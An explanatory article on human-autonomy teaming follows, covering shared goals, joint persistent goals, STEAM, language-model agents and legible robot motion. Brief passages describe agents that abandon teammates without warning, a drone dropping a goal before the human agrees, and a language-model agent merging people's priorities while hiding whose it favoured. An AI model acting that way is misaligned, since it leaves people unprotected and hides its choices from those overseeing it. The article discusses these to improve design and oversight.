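# What humans and autonomous agents need to know about each other's goals, intentions, limits and coming difficulties

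## What a human-autonomy team is and what its members must know

A human-autonomy team is at least one person and at least one autonomous agent who have distinct roles and work interdependently toward a common goal. An autonomous agent is a machine that chooses some of its own actions in pursuit of a goal. It can be a robot, a drone or software. The idea goes back to the 1990s, though the name is newer, and most of the research comes from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), robotics and multi-agent systems. Because the members depend on each other's work, each needs to know about the others' goals, intentions, limits and coming difficulties.

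The members of a human-autonomy team must be interdependent, both in what they do and in the outcome, and each must hold a distinct role that the others recognise. The machine must also have a degree of agency, meaning some latitude to decide and act by itself. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 review of the field's vocabulary, treats this definition as central. It comes from the psychologist O'Neill and his colleagues, who wanted to survey the experiments on human-autonomy teams. O'Neill explains in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* that they needed a rule for which studies to include, because authors were using the term loosely, often for ordinary automation. Seventy-six studies met the definition.

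Agency is a matter of degree, and engineers commonly grade automation on a ten-level scale. A machine starts to count as a team member at about the fifth level, where it works out a course of action unprompted and carries it out once a person approves. Below that, the person does the task alone or picks from options that the machine supplies. From the seventh level up, the machine acts first and at most informs people afterwards. The requirement that people recognize the machine as a team member is harder to apply because it depends on what they perceive, and O'Neill concedes that the studies did not always make clear whether participants saw it that way.

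Agency also separates autonomy from automation. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two machines that a pilot might trust with their life. An autopilot is automation because it performs a fixed, narrow function that the pilot can easily check. Setting its heading is much like choosing a floor in a lift. A drone that flies as the pilot's wingman is autonomous because it must decide how to respond to events that nobody specified beforehand. The pilot has to ask of the drone, but not of the autopilot, whether it will help when needed and whether its assessment of the threats matches their own.

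The contrast is less clear than the example suggests. Lyons and colleagues themselves hold that, since both machines run algorithms, the distinction depends on how people perceive them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report on military uses of AI, instead uses two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? By that test, a spacecraft that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that one action, even though engineers programmed the response in advance, while a soldier who may act only on orders has little. The questions are useful because a team member can be free to act on its own in one task but not in another. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, describes a similar shift in robotics: designers now ask which functions to give the robot, which to leave with the person, and how that division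 should change as the work does.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "team" because he thinks it suggests more than designers can deliver. He argues that a term like "supertool" would make it clearer that the machine serves human goals under human control. The National Academies committee replies that military units have long worked with animals, that membership depends on what a member contributes, and that calling a machine a teammate does not give it a person's authority or responsibility. It also admits that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of what a good teammate must do. The label makes little difference to what the members need to know. A soldier who relies on a drone that picks its own route has to think about what it will do next, which isn't necessary with a helmet or a map.

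### The convoy example

*Navigating Team Cognition* (Carraway, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes an imagined mission that illustrates these dependencies clearly. A convoy of vehicles is approaching a busy road where someone has reported a suspicious package. A scout team of one person, two ground robots and one drone goes out to search. The team must finish before the convoy arrives, because the convoy can't proceed until the road is clear. The person (the scout) must stay a safe distance from the package. The drone can watch for attackers or search for a remote detonator, but not both.

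The package may be harmless, take time to disable, or explode and leave the road impassable. If the team finds several packages where it expected one, it can call for more help, or the convoy can slow down or take another route. Carraway and colleagues wrote the example to explain a proposed display of a team's goals and projections; they did not run it as an experiment.

Team members are interdependent when one member's success depends on what another does. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, trace interdependence to capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources a member needs to do an activity competently alone. When one member lacks capacity, another can make up for it. They call a dependency hard if the joint work cannot go on without it and soft if it only offers a chance to do the work better. The scout cannot safely approach the package,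 so the dependency on a robot there is hard. A message from the robot that it is running late meets a soft dependency, as does a warning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues have the impression that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies, but they offer no measurements.

Teams also differ in how much their members depend on each other. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* lists four types of interdependence, from the least coordination required to the most. Two ground robots that sweep separate stretches of road without any contact have pooled interdependence. The convoy must wait for the sweep to end, so its interdependence with the scouts is sequential. Interdependence is reciprocal when members take turns, as when a robot sends images, the scout judges them and the robot then moves closer.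 In team interdependence, members work at the same time and may act jointly, as when the drone keeps watch over a robot at the package.

When one team member makes up for something another lacks, this tends to create a new dependency. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the missing sight, but the person then has to control where the dog leads. Similarly, a scout who sends a robot to the package has to find out what the robot detects there and tell it how to respond. On this view, the dependencies in a team determine what knowledge its members have to share, so a designer who identifies the dependencies can work out what that knowledge is.

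Much of that knowledge takes the form of mental models. A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system, task or teammate behaves. People use it to "describe, explain, and predict" (*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, 2022). The scout's model of the drone might include how long it can stay in the air and what makes it turn back. Team members have shared mental models when their pictures of the task and the team are similar. According to Lyons and colleagues, these models cover the equipment, the procedures, each member's strengths and weaknesses, and who depends on whom. Shared models need not include everything each member knows, because sharing it all would overload communication and remove the reason for having separate members. An agent can hold a stored or learned model of the scout, but *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* leaves open how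 far the human concept applies to machines and how to measure it in a mixed team.

A mental model is fairly lasting, while situation awareness concerns the moment. In 1988 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Suppose a ground robot's camera picks up a second package. A scout who notices it on the screen has the first level. The scout has the second on understanding that the team now has two packages to deal with and equipment for one. The scout has the third on estimating that the road will still be blocked when the convoy arrives, which requires knowing roughly how long a robot needs per package. Researchers disagree on whether a machine can have situation awareness. Carraway and colleagues sidestep the dispute by saying that, whatever one calls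 it, the human members must be able to see the relevant information.

### Five things to know about a teammate

Because the members of the scout team depend on each other, the person and the machine each need to know the other's goals, priorities, intent, progress and limits.

The team's goal is a clear road by the time the convoy arrives. A ground robot with the narrower goal of finding the reported package would stop once it had found it, leaving a second package further along the road. The scout therefore needs to know which goal the robot is pursuing. The robot also needs updates, because finding a package creates new goals of examining it and disposing of it. Whether a machine can share a goal, or only hold one that matches, is a separate question.

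Members can agree on every goal and still fail each other if they rank the goals differently. Watching for attackers and searching for a detonator both protect the convoy, but the drone can do only one of them. If the scout believes the drone is on guard while it is searching for a detonator, the scout will take risks, expecting protection that is not there. The drone also needs to know the scout's priorities, and to be told when a report of gunmen nearby changes them.

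Intent is narrower than a goal: it is the subgoal or action that a member has settled on for the near future. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a teammate who announces a plan to complete the tasks in area 3. A machine's intent can simply be the action its planning software has selected. A scout who knows the drone's priorities knows that it will search for a detonator at some point. The scout also needs to know the drone's intent, for example that it is about to leave its post, while there is still time to take cover or object. Likewise, a robot that is about to move the package needs to know whether the scout intends to walk closer.

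Team members also need to know whether each other's work is on schedule. To decide whether to ask the convoy to slow down, the scout needs more than a status line that reads "searching"; the scout needs to know how much of the road the robots have covered and how much they should have covered by now. Carraway and colleagues centre their proposal on such gaps between what was planned and what happens, because a gap in one task can upset the goals that depend on that task. The robots may also be waiting on the scout. To choose sensibly between waiting and moving on to the next stretch, a robot needs to know whether the scout has finished judging its images.

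The members must also know the limits of each other's abilities. Some limits in the example are fixed and known beforehand, such as the drone's single task and the scout's safe distance. Others depend on circumstances. Johnson and colleagues describe a robot that may have every skill needed to fetch a can of soda and still fail because its battery is low or it is too slow to deliver within thirty seconds. Similarly, a ground robot might be able to inspect packages in general, but not this one, in the rain, with ten minutes left. A scout who does not know this will give it the job and discover the problem too late to send for anyone else. A member who knows both a teammate's progress and its limits can foresee difficulties that would not be apparent from either alone.

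### The ten challenges and their forerunners

Aviation researchers had assembled much of this list before the term "human-autonomy team" came into use. Billings (1991), in the NASA memorandum *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, started from the premise that the pilot bears final responsibility for the flight. To command, the pilot must be involved, which requires being informed and able to monitor the automation. Monitoring works only if the automation normally behaves predictably. Pilots fail too, so the automation should also monitor them. Each side can usefully monitor the other only if it understands what the other is trying to accomplish, so Billings concluded that each element of the system must know the others' intent. Among the accidents he had in mind was one involving a China Airlines 747 off San Francisco, in which automatic equipment was operating at its limit and either it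 gave no warning or the crew did not detect the condition.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduced the requirements to two. Users must be able to see what an agent is doing and will do next (observability), and to redirect it when they see a need to intervene (directability).

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, made the list longer again, and started from people. Joint activity, they argued, requires participants who agree to work together, can predict each other, can direct each other and maintain common ground, which is the pertinent knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share. Common ground takes effort even among well-equipped humans. At an Army exercise they watched a brigade commander call a member of his staff to make sure that he had seen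 a critical event on the shared display, because the display gave no sign of who had noticed it. To be a team player, on their account, an agent must:

1. enter into a "Basic Compact", an often tacit agreement to pursue joint goals, repair misunderstandings and signal when it cannot or will not continue;
2. model the other participants' intentions and actions, including whether they are in trouble;
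3. be predictable, and be able to predict others;
4. accept direction as conditions and priorities change;
5. make its own status and intentions obvious;
6. observe and interpret the signals that others give of theirs;
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes;
8. plan collaboratively, treating every plan as tentative;
9. help to direct teammates' attention to what matters;
10. help to keep down the cost of all this coordination.

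Goals, intent, progress and limits all appear here in some form. Priorities have no item of their own but are covered under direction and the negotiation of goals. Limits appear in several places, and the clearest example is under attention. When ice on a wing makes an aircraft pull to one side, the automation compensates, and the crew may notice nothing wrong until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct and they have to take over unprepared. Klein and colleagues therefore want an agent to signal that it is having trouble before it fails. They doubt that a fixed alarm threshold will work, because it usually goes off too early or too late.

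Some of the challenges conflict. For example, an agent that adapts to its teammates may become harder for them to predict, and people may then hesitate to adapt to it in return. In 2004, Klein and colleagues judged that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make, and they compared future agents to a young child or a novice on the team. They drew the ten challenges from human coordination and from breakdowns in aviation, and offered them as a guide for research and design without testing them.

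Ten years later Johnson and colleagues grouped eight of the ten under three properties. They put revealing status, interpreting signals and managing attention under observability; the compact, models of others and mutual prediction under predictability; and direction and goal negotiation under directability. In the 2004 list, agents had to accept direction. Johnson and colleagues extend directability to include agents influencing people, even if only by giving a warning that is likely to change what they do. They want designers to provide enough of each property to support the dependencies a team actually has, rather than as much as possible, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

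## Shared goals, priorities and commitments

Two members of a team can have the same goal, compatible goals, or a joint goal. Two ground robots from different units have the same goal if each is trying to clear the same road, but if neither has any record of the other, each may search a stretch that the other has already covered. Two drivers on a motorway have compatible goals, since each wants to get home safely and both can succeed if they follow the rules. Members have a joint goal when they pursue an outcome together and each knows that the others are pursuing it too. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast ordinary traffic, which signs and rules coordinate but nobody would call teamwork, with a convoy, whose drivers seem to act more like a single agent.

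An observer cannot always tell these cases apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people scattered around a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. A troupe of dancers could make the same movements as part of a performance. The difference matters when something goes wrong. If one person turns back, the others running from the rain have no reason to change what they are doing, but the dancers have to adapt or the piece fails.

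### Shared intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed conditions that are together sufficient for two people to share an intention, for example to paint a house:

1. Each intends that the two of them paint the house.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both people's intentions, and by way of plans that mesh.
3. Both of these facts are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

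Two people's plans mesh when they can carry out both. If one plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it purple, their plans do not mesh. To cooperate, they must also intend their plans to mesh. If the plans fit only by luck, and neither person would adjust if they stopped fitting, the two are not really cooperating. They can have different reasons for taking part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of legislators from rival parties, who can pass a law together even though each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

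Bratman explains shared intention in terms of the ordinary intentions of individuals. Searle thinks that acting together requires a separate kind of attitude, a "we-intention". Margaret Gilbert thinks that it requires a joint commitment that nobody may withdraw from unless the others agree. Bratman's approach is the most convenient for engineers, because planning software already has something like individual intentions. But he limits his account to groups in which no member has authority over another, which he compares to duets and quartets rather than orchestras with conductors. In the scout team, the scout can overrule the drone, but not vice versa. The three conditions also don't specify what a member should do after discovering that the goal is out of reach.

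### Joint persistent goals

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) starts from an example of that problem. Driver A is leading driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the intention, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. If B recognises a street and knows the way from there, he may pull over to enjoy the view. Even if neither of these things happens, the possibility can lead each driver to misread the other. When A makes a turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B stops with car trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on.

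Levesque and colleagues first define a persistent goal for a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* is false, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* can never be true, or that its reason *q* for wanting *p* no longer holds. Replacing "the agent believes" with "the members mutually believe" does not give a working definition of a team's goal, because members can learn things separately. A member that privately discovers that *p* is impossible must drop the goal at once, even though the team does not yet mutually believe this.

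They therefore define a weaker attitude. A member has *p* as a weak goal if one of the following holds:

- it does not believe that *p* is true yet, and wants *p* to become true;
- it believes that *p* is true, and wants the team to believe this mutually;
- it believes that *p* can never be true, and wants the team to believe this mutually.

The members have a joint persistent goal *p*, relative to the reason *q*, if:

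1. they mutually believe that *p* is currently false;
2. they mutually believe that they all want *p* to become true;
3. until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* can never be true, or that *q* is false, they mutually believe that each of them has *p* as a weak goal.

The duty to tell one's partners follows from the third clause. A member that privately learns that *p* is achieved or impossible stops trying to bring *p* about, so it can keep its weak goal only by wanting the team to know. Levesque and colleagues prove that this new commitment lasts until the team knows. Their definition of a weak goal does not cover a member that privately discovers that *q* is false and the goal is therefore irrelevant. Later definitions do, including the one in the computer scientist Peter Stone's teaching slides.

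A team member may not quit on suspicion alone, even if it thinks its partner is about to tell it to stop. Levesque and colleagues consider this rational because a member that is wasting its effort can count on being told, while a team whose members quit at the first doubt would break up.

A joint intention is a joint persistent goal of doing something together, with the participants mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. This explains why people say "ready" before they lift a piano and "uh-huh" while someone gives them directions. A joint intention doesn't commit anyone to do their part regardless of the others, so someone who sees that nobody is holding the other end of the piano may refuse to lift.

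Mutual belief requires A to believe the fact, believe that B believes it, believe that B believes that A believes it, and so on without end. If a radio can lose messages, every acknowledgement must itself be acknowledged. Levesque and colleagues assume that members can always reach mutual belief, and that a member that judges a goal impossible never changes its mind. They suggest that *q* could include an expiry date for cases where agreement never comes. Programmers usually have an agent treat a fact as mutually believed once the agent believes that everyone on the team believes it. This may be less of a compromise than it seems, because *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) gives an example of joint behaviour without common belief and shows that a variant of common belief is enough.

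### What the drone must tell its partners

In the convoy example, let *p* be "the road is clear before the convoy arrives" and *q* be "the convoy needs this road". The scout, the two ground robots and the drone hold *p* as a joint persistent goal. Suppose the drone spots three packages besides the one already reported. Each robot needs ten minutes per package, so four packages will take the two robots twenty minutes, but the convoy is fifteen minutes away.

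The drone now believes that *p* can never be true, so it stops trying to make it true. It still has to make the scout and both robots aware that the road will not be clear in time, so it can't just fly home. If a robot behind a building doesn't acknowledge the message, the drone has to try again. Until the others hear, they are right to carry on, so a robot may keep driving towards a package and the scout may stay in a dangerous spot for nothing. Once all four mutually believe that the goal is impossible, the commitment ends, and they need a new goal, such as stopping the convoy. The drone would also have to tell its partners if it saw that the packages were empty boxes and the road was already clear, or if it heard that the convoy had taken another route.

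The definition has three gaps. The convoy commander is not a party to the scout team's commitment, so no team member has to tell the commander, who most needs to know. A designer would have to include the commander in the team or add a separate duty. The definition also treats belief as all or nothing, so a drone that gives the team a one-in-three chance of finishing on time does not have to report it. Finally, the drone could be wrong to give up, because the scout may know of a disposal crew nearby. The drone's message gives the scout a chance to correct it, but by then the drone has stopped working on the goal. Where a person has the final say, a designer may prefer that the drone carry on until that person agrees it should stop.

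### SharedPlans and STEAM

In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) focus more on how members divide the work. In their SharedPlans theory, a group with a collaborative plan has mutual belief in at least part of a "recipe" for the task, individual intentions that the whole task and each partner's share succeed, and plans for the parts.

Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Neither needs to know the details of the other's dish, but they can't both use the same pan at the same time. Kate intends *to* make the appetiser. She also intends *that* Dan be able to make the lasagna. This second kind of intention gives her a reason to leave him the pan, help him and pass on useful information, but it does not lead her to cook the lasagna herself. The plan can be incomplete at any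 stage. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without having a recipe, or the two may not have decided who does a particular job. If it turns out that someone can't do their part, the group goes back to a less complete plan and revises it.

SharedPlans would give a drone a reason to warn the convoy commander, whether or not the commander belongs to the scout team, because the drone intends that the convoy get through safely.

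Both theories are specifications for designers rather than programs. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes a working system called STEAM, which is based on joint intentions and borrows from SharedPlans. Tambe had been building software pilots for simulated military helicopters, and at first wrote separate coordination rules for each situation. The pilots failed in ways he hadn't foreseen. In one case, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the company at the battle position. In another, a scout helicopter crashed into a hillside and the rest waited indefinitely for its report. In a third, a whole company ran out of ammunition and failed to infer that its mission was over.

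STEAM replaced these special rules with 283 general ones. Before a team starts a joint task, the leader announces it and every member confirms. No member can end the task without telling the others. Programmers specify how each task depends on its members' roles. If a scout crashes, the agents can then infer that the scouting has failed and look for another member to take it over. When a member announces that a task has ended, it adds whatever the team needs for the next step. For instance, a pilot that sees a tank on the route gives the tank's position so the others can avoid it.

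Telling everyone everything would be expensive, and radio messages can give away a team's position. A STEAM agent therefore sends a message only if

*τ × C(miscoordination) > C(communication)*

where *τ* is the probability that the others do not already know the fact, and the two costs are those of acting out of step and of sending the message. Tambe extended the rule to uncertain cases. If *δ* is the probability that an event really does end the joint task, the agent announces the end only if

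*δ × τ × C(miscoordination) > C(communication) + (1 − δ) × C(nuisance)*

where the nuisance cost is that of calling off a task for no reason. If *δ* is low and a false alarm would be costly, the agent can instead report a *threat* to the task, which warns the others without telling them to stop. This is what the drone needs when it thinks that the road will probably not be clear in time.

Tambe compared STEAM agents with "cautious" agents that always communicated and "reckless" ones that rarely did. In a four-helicopter attack mission under six different conditions, the STEAM team succeeded every time. The cautious team also succeeded, but sent ten to twenty times as many messages. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a crucial message. It managed a separate transport mission with one or two messages, until Tambe made the transport helicopters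 arrive late. STEAM's general rules carried over well to the transport pilots, who needed no new coordination rules, but a simulated football team could use only 38% of the STEAM rules, partly because its players were poor at recognising what their teammates were doing.

These results show that explicit commitments can prevent coordination failures. But the teams contained only software agents that all followed the same rules, and a person might not confirm every task or report every discovery. STEAM estimated probabilities only as low, medium or high, and relied on programmers to supply the costs.

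### Priorities and the Basic Compact

A joint persistent goal does not specify how the drone should rank its two tasks, guarding the scout and searching for a detonator. If the drone puts the search first and the scout puts guard duty first, both are still working toward a clear road. The drone can leave its post to search without having to report anything, because it does not believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. The scout then walks forward unprotected, even though every condition of the joint persistent goal is still met. Levesque and colleagues admit in a footnote that it would be better to include changing priorities and to let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one.

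Bratman's requirement that plans mesh covers this case, since the scout's walk depends on the protection the drone has just withdrawn. But members can only mesh plans they know about, and simply ranking their tasks is too crude a guide. "Guarding before searching" would keep the drone on guard forever, because the scout is never completely safe. A more useful rule would have the drone search while the scout is under cover and return if anyone reports gunmen.

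The National Academies committee concedes that the meaning of "goal alignment" in a team is unclear. Ryan Quandt, who reviewed its report in 2023, says one reason is that goals come in layers. Ground soldiers may have to secure a position while pilots destroy a target, and the soldiers can't succeed until the pilots have. If the enemy has already abandoned the target, both groups' aims change. The soldiers may learn this first, and the pilots will keep treating the target as urgent until the soldiers tell them.

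Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, likewise object that definitions based on a common goal overlook conflicts among several goals. Under their Basic Compact, the often tacit agreement to work together, members relax some of their own short-term goals for the sake of the joint activity. In their version of the two-car example, Alice leads Bob home from a party. She drives more slowly than she would alone and gives up a shorter route because it would be harder for Bob to follow. People have to keep renewing the compact, and its strength varies. Some teams with a weak compact deliberately choose simpler plans.

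Under the compact's more lenient rule about leaving, a member may drop out while the goal is still achievable, as long as it signals first. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* gives the example of a driver rushing someone to hospital, who turns on the hazard lights to warn others that the car will no longer behave predictably. If headquarters recalled the drone for a more urgent mission, the drone could leave after warning the scout. Under a joint persistent goal, it could only leave if *q* already allowed for a recall. On Gilbert's view, it would need the scout's agreement. The compact's rule suits a military team best, since headquarters will sometimes have more urgent work, but it only protects the scout if the warning leaves enough time to take cover.

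When priorities change, the members may have to negotiate. The *Ten challenges* article says agents should convey both their current goals and the ones they might adopt, so that the right people can take part in the decision. Software that takes a fixed list of goals and returns a finished plan can't do this. Suppose someone reports gunmen while the drone is searching. A drone that can negotiate would tell the scout that it is halfway through the search and could be back on guard in one minute. The scout could then call it back, or stay under cover until the search is finished.

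STEAM has no such exchange. If a member disagrees, the leader's choice prevails, and Tambe leaves negotiation to later research. A human leader might be content with this, but the scout can settle a disagreement with the drone only if the scout knows about it. An agent's goals can sometimes be inferred from its behaviour, but how it ranks them may not show until two of them conflict, which may be too late.

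### Tools or teammates

These theories rely on words such as "intend", "believe" and "commit". One objection to applying the theories to machines is that a drone has no intentions, so it cannot share any with a person or be a teammate.

The functional reply is that intentions matter to a team because of how they shape an agent's behaviour. An agent with an intention sticks to it, works out how to achieve it and rejects options that conflict with it. Software can do all of this. STEAM's pilots kept their joint goals, dropped them only under stated conditions and told each other when they did. Whether the rest of the company was left waiting did not depend on whether the pilots really intended anything. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2022) goes further and proposes an account of joint action that does not depend on the participants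 having particular mental states. If that account is right, the objection is much weaker.

Quandt argues that a purely functional account of teams may miss shared intent. A person who sits at a station and follows orders, unaware of the goal or of the others working towards it, is not on a team even if the work contributes to the goal. This is a good objection to defining a teammate as anything with an assigned role. It is weaker against a definition based on commitments, which also excludes this person, because someone who does not know the goal can't tell the others that it has become impossible.

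The case for calling machines tools is stronger on responsibility and expectations. People can hold a human teammate to account for abandoning a post without warning, but not a drone. Lyons and colleagues argue that people who work closely with a machine draw on social habits that evolved for cooperating with people, and that this can make joint work more fluent. The same habits could mislead a scout into expecting loyalty from a drone that nobody programmed to protect the scout first. Lyons and colleagues themselves hold that teammates must share goals and also intend to support them.

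Ten researchers presented a paper at the BritCHI conference in November 2026 that splits the dispute into three questions. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary by RC Trust, the German research centre where two of them work, lists these as what a system does, how people experience it and what role it should be allowed to play. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, but its distinction is useful here. The drone may keep and report its commitments as a teammate would, and the scout may come to see it as a comrade, but neither makes the drone responsible if the scout gets hurt. The functional reply is therefore enough to justify designing machines around joint goals while leaving responsibility with people.

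### Goals given in natural language

STEAM's programmers wrote out each joint task, the conditions that would end it and each member's role. People usually use ordinary sentences to give goals to language-model agents, which use a language model to plan and to operate other software. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), part of a report by the AAMAS research community on autonomous agents, points out that such instructions tend to be much clearer about the outcome than about who has the authority to decide what. In its example, someone asks a personal assistant to organise a busy week. The assistant may be free to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, and the user may have stated neither rule. It also has to work out which preferences are lasting and which apply only to this week.

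Suppose the scout tells a language-model agent that controls the drone, "Search the road for packages and tell me when it's clear." The instruction doesn't mention the convoy, so the agent has no deadline and can't tell when the search has become pointless. It also doesn't specify whether searching takes priority over guarding, or whether the agent has permission to contact the convoy. Taken literally, it requires a message only if the search succeeds, whereas a joint persistent goal also requires one if the search becomes impossible or irrelevant.

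A capable model may fill these gaps sensibly, but the scout can't see how it did so. Mirsky and colleagues warn that an agent can give a plausible account of what a person wants without keeping a consistent model of it or revising that model properly when new evidence arrives. A common protocol lets several agents exchange messages, but it doesn't establish who is responsible for each subtask, which commitments they share or what should happen when one of them can't deliver. People who instruct the same agent may also have different priorities for good reasons, and an agent that merges these into one recommendation can hide whose priorities it put first.

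Mirsky and colleagues propose combining language models with explicit records of goals, intentions and commitments. The model would suggest what a person means, and the record would show the evidence for that interpretation and how certain it is. Software coordinating several agents would also track outstanding commitments, so that when one agent fails, the others adjust instead of the system just calling the model again. The drone's record could include the deadline, the reason for the search, the people to inform and the conditions for leaving its post. The scout could then check and correct it. Mirsky and colleagues have not tested this design, and they caution that guarantees from the older theories may fail if the model misinterprets the instruction.

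The agent could also ask whenever something is unclear, but frequent requests for approval burden people, and handing over a decision doesn't help if the person lacks the time or context to make it. A scout under fire can't answer a series of questions about search patterns. Mirsky and colleagues suggest letting users limit an agent's choices without specifying every action. For example, the scout could decide before the mission that the drone may leave its post only while the scout is under cover, and let the drone plan the rest of the search.

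## Intentions: showing what one will do next and reading it in others

A scout may not know what a drone will do in the next minute, even if the two agree on every goal and priority and on what the drone may do without asking. A plan is the series of steps a team member expects to take to reach its goal, such as searching three buildings for a detonator and then returning to guard the scout. Intent covers only the near future, such as searching the middle building next. The drone can revise its plan without giving up its goal, and it can choose its next step before planning further.

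Communicating intent also takes little information. Lyons and colleagues cite research on human teams in which the best performers conveyed their high-level intent well and did not try to share everything they knew.

A drone working with a scout can express intent about the task ("I will search area 3") or intent to help its partner ("I can see you're struggling, so I'll help"). One action can involve both, as when the drone searches area 3 because the scout needs it done. The scout can use task intent to predict where the drone will be. Intent to help is more useful when something unplanned happens, because the scout wants to know whether the drone will come back if shooting starts.

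A machine's intent to help is harder to establish than its intent about the task. In one study that Lyons and colleagues describe, people judged a robot more benevolent and more honest when it came with a statement that it would sacrifice itself for others. The result shows only what people believed about the robot, and any designer can add such a statement. To help in practice, an agent has to notice that a person is in difficulty, work out what would help and be able to do it. In 2021, Lyons and colleagues found little research on algorithms that could detect such difficulty.

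### Why a known goal does not settle the next action

The scout may know that the drone is looking for a detonator but not which building it will enter first. Several orders of searching the buildings may be equally good. The drone may also have information that the scout lacks, such as a low battery or a strong wind on one side of the street, that makes an odd-looking route the best one. It may also change its plan halfway through.

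Replanning matters more with newer agents. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that older planning software chose from actions its designers could list in advance. An agent built on a language model can set its own subgoals, pick up new tools, delegate work and change course as results come in, so its path takes shape only as it acts. A model update, changed background instructions or a growing memory of past sessions can also lead the "same" agent to make different choices. Lou and colleagues conclude that an understanding reached at one moment may not hold later. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it is a good reason to keep conveying intent throughout a task instead of agreeing on a plan at the start.

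### Explicable, predictable and legible behaviour

An agent can convey intent without any message, because people who watch it draw conclusions from how it moves. Roboticists used several overlapping words for behaviour that makes this easy until Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, sorted them out:

- Behaviour is *explicable* if it is close to what the observer would expect of an agent with a known goal.
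- Behaviour is *predictable* if the observer knows the goal and can tell, from what the agent has done so far, how it will carry on.
- Behaviour is *legible* if it helps the observer to work out which of several possible goals the agent has.

They illustrate the differences with an agent that crosses a grid and cannot go backwards. If it heads straight for a known goal, its behaviour is explicable. If it takes a longer route because its protruding arm might hit a wall, an observer who doesn't know about the arm will find the route inexplicable. If two equally short routes lead to the goal, both are explicable, but the observer can't predict which one the agent will take until it makes a move that rules one out. If there are three possible goals, a legible agent starts with a step that makes sense for only one of them.

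An inexplicable agent can still be predictable. Once the agent with the protruding arm has started its detour, there may be only one way for it to finish, so the observer can predict the rest while still wondering why it went that way. Lyons and colleagues describe a similar case in a video game where people and software flew spaceships together. The software had learned to spin its ship constantly for no reason that a partner could see, but this did not hinder the human player, who had to shoot. A Pac-Man program that ignored nearby food and moved towards a hostile ghost was worse, because its behaviour was neither explicable nor predictable.

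All three properties can be expressed as quantities that an agent can calculate. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines legibility as the probability an observer assigns to the agent's real goal after seeing part of its behaviour, and predictability as the probability the observer assigns to the way the agent actually continues. Explicability depends on how far the agent's behaviour is from the nearest plan the observer would have expected.

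Each of these calculations needs a model of the observer, including what that person believes about the agent's abilities. If the model is wrong, the agent's behaviour won't be clear to the actual observer. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to an agent's quirks. They will still need it to be predictable and legible, because even someone who understands the drone perfectly has to know which building it is going to. Sometimes the only workable plan will seem strange to the observer. The agent then has to explain what the observer doesn't know, for example that the direct route is too windy.

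Legible behaviour can be dangerous when adversaries are watching. Chakraborti and colleagues treat hiding a goal as the reverse problem, in which the agent picks behaviour that fits as many goals as possible. In the convoy example, a flight path that makes the drone's target obvious to the scout may make it equally obvious to a gunman, so a radio message might be safer.

### The mathematics of legible motion

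In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) proposed a way for a robot to calculate how clear its movements are. They assumed that people expect a robot to be efficient, which means keeping some quantity low, such as the length of its path. The most predictable path to a goal is then the one with the lowest value of that quantity.

To measure legibility, the robot estimates what the observer will conclude from the part of the path seen so far. Suppose the robot started at *S* and has reached *Q*, and let *V*(*Q*, *G*) be the lowest possible cost of getting from *Q* to a goal *G*. The probability that the observer assigns to *G* is

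*P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q, G)) ÷ exp(−V(S, G))*

where *P(G)* is how likely *G* seemed beforehand. The formula compares the cost of reaching *G* by way of *Q* with the cost of going there directly. The more effort the robot would have wasted if *G* were its goal, the less likely *G* becomes. The legibility of the whole path is the average probability of the true goal along the way:

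*legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt*

The weight *f(t)* is larger near the start, since almost any path makes its goal clear by the end.

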